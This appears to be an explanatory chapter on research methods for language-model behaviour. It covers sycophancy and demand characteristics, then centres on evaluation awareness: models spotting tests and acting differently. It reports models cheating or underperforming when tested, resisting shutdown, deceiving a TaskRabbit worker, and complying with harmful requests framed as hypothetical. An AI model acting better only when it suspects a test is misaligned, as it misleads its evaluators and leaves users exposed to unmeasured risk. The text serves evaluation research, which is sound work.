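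The experiment is therefore better evidence of what models do without further instructions than of what they want. The player's freedom is also narrow, since it can choose only among six goals that someone else wrote. The result still matters to companies that let an agent decide what to work on next, because an agent that keeps repeating its first success will look productive while neglecting other tasks.

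### Instructions from the provider and the user

A researcher can read the instructions she wrote herself, but if she runs the coffee study in a shop's chat assistant, she usually can't see the system prompt. It may tell the assistant to recommend the shop's own brand or never to call a product expensive. The single sentences in the web-shop experiment show how much one such line could matter. Two assistants that run on the same weights may give opposite advice because of their prompts, and a researcher who compares them as models will wrongly attribute the difference to the weights.

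She can avoid most of this by using the programming interface and writing the system prompt herself. If she wants to study the assistant itself, its hidden prompt is part of what she is studying and should stay, but her conclusion then applies to that assistant on that date, not to every product that uses the same model.

The user's remarks can also work as an instruction. Lin defines sycophancy as fitting an answer to the user's stated beliefs, even when this makes the answer less truthful, and traces sycophancy to training on human feedback. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether $8 is a fair price for the coffee. The model says yes in 60% of runs when she gives no opinion, 80% when she first says that the price seems fair to her, and 35% when she says it seems outrageous. The 45-point gap between the last two rates measures how much her stated opinion changes the model's answers.

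Lin distinguishes sycophancy from acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement. When the coffee question comes after the user has called the price outrageous, a sycophantic model says no, it isn't fair, while an acquiescent model still says yes. A shift towards the user's view isn't always a fault, since she may have information about coffee prices that the model lacks. Questions with a known answer make a cleaner test, because no new information could justify the shift. An example is a model agreeing with a user who says she thinks twelve times twelve is 146.

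Psychologists use group pressure to study conformity in people. Lin warns that copying this method by telling a model that everyone agrees with a claim may only make words of agreement more likely to follow. Conformity in people involves status and the wish to belong, and a change in the model's answer doesn't show that either is present.

### Whether a model has a default

Research results support two different answers to whether a model has any behaviour of its own, given how much instructions, roles and passing remarks change what it does.

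Different models can behave differently when given the same instructions. In the potion game, five models received the same text and behaved in five different ways, while the 50 runs of any one model resembled each other. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to act as the university students who had played the game changed little. Turning the potions into acrobatic moves or giving everything invented names also made little difference, although Claude did better with the acrobatics. The two versions of GPT-4o in the Milgram story also differed under identical prompts. The prompts can't explain these differences, so they must come from the models.

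The other answer is that "default" only names whatever behaviour the researcher's prompt happened to bring out. Lin calls much personality testing of models "prompt archaeology", meaning that it uses repeated questioning to find which features of a prompt produce a consistent pattern. No experiment can remove the prompt, because a model that receives no text gives no answer to measure. An empty system prompt doesn't make the model neutral either, since its developers have trained it to answer as a helpful assistant, which is also a role. Argyle and colleagues go further and argue that a model contains many distributions of answers, and that the right context can bring out each one. On that view, no single distribution is the model's real one.

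A person is also always in some situation, but she had preferences before the experiment and keeps them afterwards. A model version's whole pattern of responses to every possible prompt is just as fixed, though less familiar. A default is a reasonable summary of part of that pattern, if the researcher specifies which part. For example, a researcher could write 20 prompts that describe the coffee task in different ways and never mention money, thrift or personality. If one model buys at $8 in 65% to 75% of runs under every prompt, and another in 30% to 45%, each has a default in a useful sense. If a model's rate ranges from 5% to 95% across the prompts, it has no default for this question.

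She should also find out how easily instructions change the default. Two models may both buy the coffee 70% of the time, but when the prompt adds "try to save a little money", one may drop to 60% and the other to 5%. A retailer will care more about this drop than about the 70%, because its customers will rarely use the model without instructions. The retailer should run the coffee study with its own system prompt.

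## When the subject can tell that it is being tested

Even if a researcher keeps her hypothesis out of the instructions, participants can often work it out from the rest of the experiment. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called the cues that reveal it "demand characteristics". They include campus rumours about the study, how the researcher recruits people, the look of the laboratory and the procedure itself. Someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment, for example, will realise that the researcher expects a change.

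While studying hypnosis, Orne discovered how cooperative participants are. He needed a task that people who were not hypnotised would refuse to do or would soon abandon. In one attempt, he gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually, but gave up after five and a half hours, before the participant did. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they kept going for hours. Afterwards they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they show that such compliance is possible but not how common it is.

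Orne thought that most participants want the study to succeed and so try, largely without realising it, to be a "good subject" who confirms the hypothesis. In one of his earlier experiments, the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. But he suspected that if the hypothesis is too obvious, people may bias their behaviour against it in an effort to be honest. Researchers therefore can't correct for demand characteristics by subtracting a fixed amount.

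Psychologists have several remedies. They use cover stories to hide a study's purpose, though students know about this trick, and one of Orne's participants said, "Psychologists always lie!" They keep the person running the session from knowing which group each participant is in, so that she can't give hints. They can also observe people outside the laboratory who don't know they are being studied. A shop, for instance, could charge $8 for its coffee in half its branches and count the bags sold.

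Orne also found ways to measure the effect of the cues. In one of these, the researcher describes the whole procedure to people who will not go through it and asks them to respond as if they had. If their answers match those of the real participants, the cues alone could explain the result. Schulz and Scheuber used the same idea when they had models forecast the anxiety scores of people who had read a distressing story.

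In another experiment, Orne and a colleague varied only the cues. Everyone spent four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room with a sandwich and iced water. One group first signed release forms and had a red panic button, as in experiments on sensory deprivation. The other group, of ten people, had no button and learned that they were only a control group. Although nobody was deprived, the groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures.

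### What gives a test away to a model

Orne's participants knew they were in an experiment because they had agreed to take part. A language model can recognise a test without being told, because its training text contains many exam papers, psychology questionnaires and articles about how researchers test AI. A prompt may resemble these texts in style even if the particular test item was not among them. In an early example, Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus was searching a long text when it wrote that one sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

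A model usually can't check its guess about whether it is being tested. A person who doubts a story about a company in trouble can look around the room or telephone the company. The model usually has only the text in its context window, and the researcher may have written all of it, including any emails from a worried manager. An agent with web access can look up the company, but may find that it doesn't exist.

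Models may also lack the motive Orne described. His volunteers hoped to contribute to science, and nobody has shown that models do. But developers train a model by scoring its answers, so training can reinforce any habit of responding to signs of what the scorer will reward. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which reasoning about what the scorer will reward emerged from training meant only to improve the model's abilities.

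### More questions, more flattering answers

People tend to answer questionnaires in ways that others will approve of. Psychologists call this social desirability bias and test for it with statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) explains. Hardly anyone can truthfully agree with that, so a person who agrees with many such statements is probably describing herself too favourably.

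Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of between 1 and 20 items. Each batch had its own conversation, and the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times. GPT-4's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed as follows:

| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time |
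|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the direction people generally admire. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. All eight models in the comparison shifted in the same direction, though Llama 2 shifted only slightly.

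Salecha and colleagues think the shift occurs because the models recognise a personality test. When they showed GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 five random items, the models identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing such a survey, its answers shifted about as much with one item as they did with five. A habit of agreeing with everything explains at most part of the shift, because reversing all the items only reduced it to 0.54 standard deviations.

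Items in the same batch also share a conversation, so each answer can influence the next, but this can't explain why naming the survey changed the answer to a single item. GPT-4's answers to single items were mostly near 3, the middle of the scale, perhaps because a chatbot has little basis for saying whether it enjoys parties. The words "personality survey" may have led it to describe a character, the pleasant and hard-working assistant it has learned to play. This explanation is harder to exclude, but a researcher could test it by naming the survey every time and varying only whether anyone will judge the answers.

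Whatever the cause, the bias can make a poor questionnaire look good. Lin points out that if a model agrees with nearly every admirable statement, the items will correlate strongly and Cronbach's alpha will be high, but a factor analysis may find one general factor instead of five traits. These models are now old, so the experiment needs repeating on current ones.

### Telling tests from real use

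Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model can distinguish tests from real use, that it states that it is being tested, or that it behaves differently because it has detected the test. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Most studies of whether models can recognise tests give a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

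Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best.

With a score of 0.89, the model can flag 81% of tests while wrongly flagging 19% of real conversations, assuming its ratings of test and real transcripts follow bell curves of equal width. If one conversation in 100 is a test, only about 4% of the conversations it flags are tests, so its flags are unreliable in everyday use. The same ability is a serious problem for a researcher, because the model can recognise about four of every five tests she runs.

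The scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the model under test. Li and colleagues had six models rate each other's real conversations, and all six rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in ratings, when it should have accounted for none. The wording of the question mattered too. When asked about the motivation behind certain transcripts of programming and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never called them tests, but it usually did when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a practical task, but the difference makes it difficult to speak of a single level of awareness.

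Some models may recognise little more than the layout of a benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied the format of prompts separately from their context. The best open model then scored only 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. A high score can therefore come from something as superficial as the way a question lists its options, though this doesn't show that the largest commercial models depend on format to the same extent.

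### Saying that it is a test

To find out whether a model mentions testing without being prompted, researchers usually have a second model search its written reasoning. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in some scenarios. Developers now publish similar counts in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

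These counts can have practical consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a new Anthropic model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

A low count of runs that mention testing is harder to interpret. Models that answer without written reasoning mention testing in fewer than 1% of runs, but they may still recognise tests. *Propensity Inference* (2026) limited its analysis to models whose reasoning its researchers could consistently read, because many others provided either no reasoning or only summaries, which may omit mentions of testing.

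Heidari and colleagues compared what six open models wrote with their internal activations. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an evaluator, and calculated the average difference between the activations each version produced. They then used this difference to score new prompts. At the best layer of each model, the scores separated real conversations from a test of honesty with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty test contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

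The ratings also failed to predict which replies would mention testing. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for most of the six it was no higher than with a random direction. These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that the ratings and the replies are unrelated. If only 5% of replies mention testing, even a perfect link would produce a correlation below 0.4, because the other 95% all score zero. All the prompts came from one test, so their ratings may not have varied much, which would also lower the correlation.

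When Heidari and colleagues shifted the models' activations along the direction, toward the evaluator end, several models mentioned testing more often. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B and by 0.2 for the largest Olmo model. The direction therefore affects what the models write. But it came from prompts about evaluators, so adding it may just make evaluators a more likely topic, much as mentioning them in the prompt would.

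### Behaving differently because of it

For the results of a test, what matters is whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose that the online shop from the earlier example wants to know how often its assistant promises refunds against the rules. Let $a$ be the rate in conversations that the model classifies as tests, and $b$ the rate in those it classifies as real. Let $h$ be the share of tests that it classifies as tests, and $f$ the share of real conversations that it wrongly classifies as tests. If nothing else differs, the rate in real use exceeds the rate in the test by

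$$[fa + (1-f)b] - [ha + (1-h)b] = (h-f)(b-a).$$

The error is zero if the model can't tell tests from real use ($h = f$) or if it behaves the same either way ($a = b$). With $h = 0.81$ and $f = 0.19$, as above, and rates of 2% and 10%, improper refunds would occur in 3.5% of test conversations and 8.5% of real ones.

Researchers have tried to measure $b - a$ in several ways, with conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises many of these attempts. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely in runs where they mention being tested. This correlation may not be causal, because an implausible scenario might prompt both the remark and a cautious answer. Schoen and colleagues edited the models' reasoning to add or remove sentences about being tested, and found that this changed the rate of covert actions. Knecht and colleagues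 made similar edits in open models and found at most small effects on the answers. The two studies used different models and looked at different behaviours, so both results can be right.

A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In an experiment reported in *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers measured whether models' own values biased their answers. They put a note before each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour, and the bias fell greatly in almost all the models. They argue that the models can't already have been treating the prompts as tests, because the note would then have had no effect. This is a persuasive argument that the models weren't already nearly certain they were being tested. But a model may also respond to the note as an instruction, since to a person "designed to test your behavior" sounds like a request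 to behave well. Trying a second note that announces a test of something else, such as typing speed, would help to separate the effect of knowing about a test from the effect of being told to behave well.

Models don't always behave better when they see signs of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* presented harmful requests as hypothetical. The models' reasoning then contained about twice as many signs of evaluation awareness, and models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as they switched from complying to refusing. A request that looks hypothetical may seem less dangerous to grant. Models can also underperform or cheat when they detect a test. A safety test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, so developers can't assume that the real risk is at least as high as the risk measured in the test.

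Developers have also changed models' activations directly. Li and colleagues list the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among works in which suppressing or steering internal signs of evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is better evidence than counting a model's remarks about being tested, because the prompt stays the same and the model doesn't have to mention the test. But Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and direction of such effects varied between models, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

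### Apes, horses and "knowing"

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against tempting phrases such as "the model knows it is being tested". The paper comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want, with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

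Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but they had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, later recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange.

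Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes intentions. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the site and done the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also propose a useful control for experiments in which a model with conflicting goals resists being shut down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert, mention that another is better, and see whether it wavers in the same way. If it does, the threat of shutdown explains little of the behaviour.

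Critics object to the word "know" in the title of Needham and colleagues' paper, "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated". A model that sorts other people's transcripts has shown that it can classify text, not that it knows anything about its own situation. Similarly, a network that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether the computer it runs on is indoors. The objection is right about that experiment, but it applies less to a model that mentions a test while taking it. Even then, the remark may only be a likely continuation of a prompt that looks like a test.

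Researchers in the field accept much of this criticism, including the need for better controls, but they argue that tests that search for failures don't need a control group, because a single example is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. Some also defend words such as "pretend" and "believe". Users mostly interact with one character, the assistant, and attributing beliefs and goals to it may be the simplest way to predict what it will do, even if the program that produces the character has none. Deception is also hard to define without saying what the deceiver believes.

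Summerfield and colleagues concede that apes' abilities stayed the same while AI systems' abilities are growing fast, so waiting for every possible control could make a result useless. But they reject the argument that the danger justifies a lower standard of evidence. Their position is sensible because a developer can take precautions on weak evidence without calling it strong.

Cues can ruin a test even if the subject doesn't know it is being tested, so the dispute over "knowing" matters less here. Clever Hans, the horse mentioned earlier, took his cues from his trainer's breathing and didn't need to understand that he was taking a test. A model's answers can likewise depend on signs of a test without any knowledge or plan, and the researcher will draw the wrong conclusion about real use either way. The model's intentions matter when she predicts what it will do next. If it has only learned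 that test-like prompts call for careful answers, changing the format may be enough to fix the problem, but a model that deliberately hid its behaviour might look for other signs of a test.

### Comparing the remedies

The nearest equivalent to a cover story is a more realistic scenario. In the shop's first draft, the customer might be called Test User, have the order number 12345 and explain her illness in one flawless paragraph. Real customers misspell words and forget their order numbers. The researcher can mix her scenarios with real conversations, ask a model to tell them apart, and revise her scenarios until the model does no better than chance. She should ask in several ways, because GPT-5.4's answers depended heavily on the question. A newer model may still spot signs that this one missed. Some scenarios, such as one in which an assistant happens to find proof of an affair just before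 someone is due to switch it off, remain implausible however well she writes them.

Disguising tests may also have a drawback. Orne's students distrusted honest psychologists because they had heard about dishonest ones. Future models will train on articles about realistic tests and may then mistake more real conversations for tests. By the formula above, a higher $f$ shrinks the gap between test and real use, but only because the model then behaves with customers as it does in tests, which is harmful if it cheats in tests.

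Studying records of real use is like observing people in the field. Nobody designed the conversations as tests, so they contain no signs of a test. But they show only what the current model did, and a developer usually wants to know how the next one will behave. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages, its ratings still depended on which company's model had taken part in the original conversation.

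Rare behaviour is hard to study in real conversations. If an assistant does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, a researcher has to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She also can't wait for real users to create an emergency. She needs a lawful basis for reading customers' conversations and should remove their names.

Psychology has no equivalent to internal measurements. A researcher with access to a model's activations can leave the test unchanged, suppress the internal signs that the model recognises it as a test, and see whether behaviour changes. If behaviour stays the same, either those signs had no influence on it or she failed to suppress them. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test, or the intervention may have damaged its restraint in general. The control with random changes described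 earlier helps to tell these explanations apart, as does checking that the model can no longer distinguish tests from real use when asked.

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic scenarios | The researcher can create rare and dangerous situations | A newer model may recognise them | Anyone |
| Records of real use | The requests are genuine | Rare events hardly appear, and users' privacy is at stake | Mostly the companies that run the product |
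| Internal measurements | The prompt stays the same | The intervention may miss its target or affect other behaviour | Those with access to the activations |

A retailer can combine the first two by comparing, say, 1,000 realistic test conversations about refunds with 1,000 real ones about the same kinds of complaint. If the assistant breaks the rules in 3.5% of the tests and 8.5% of the real conversations, the difference is nearly five times its standard error. The real customers may have been more persistent than the invented ones, or the assistant may have responded to signs of a test. Either way, the retailer should plan for 8.5%, even if the assistant never mentioned being tested.
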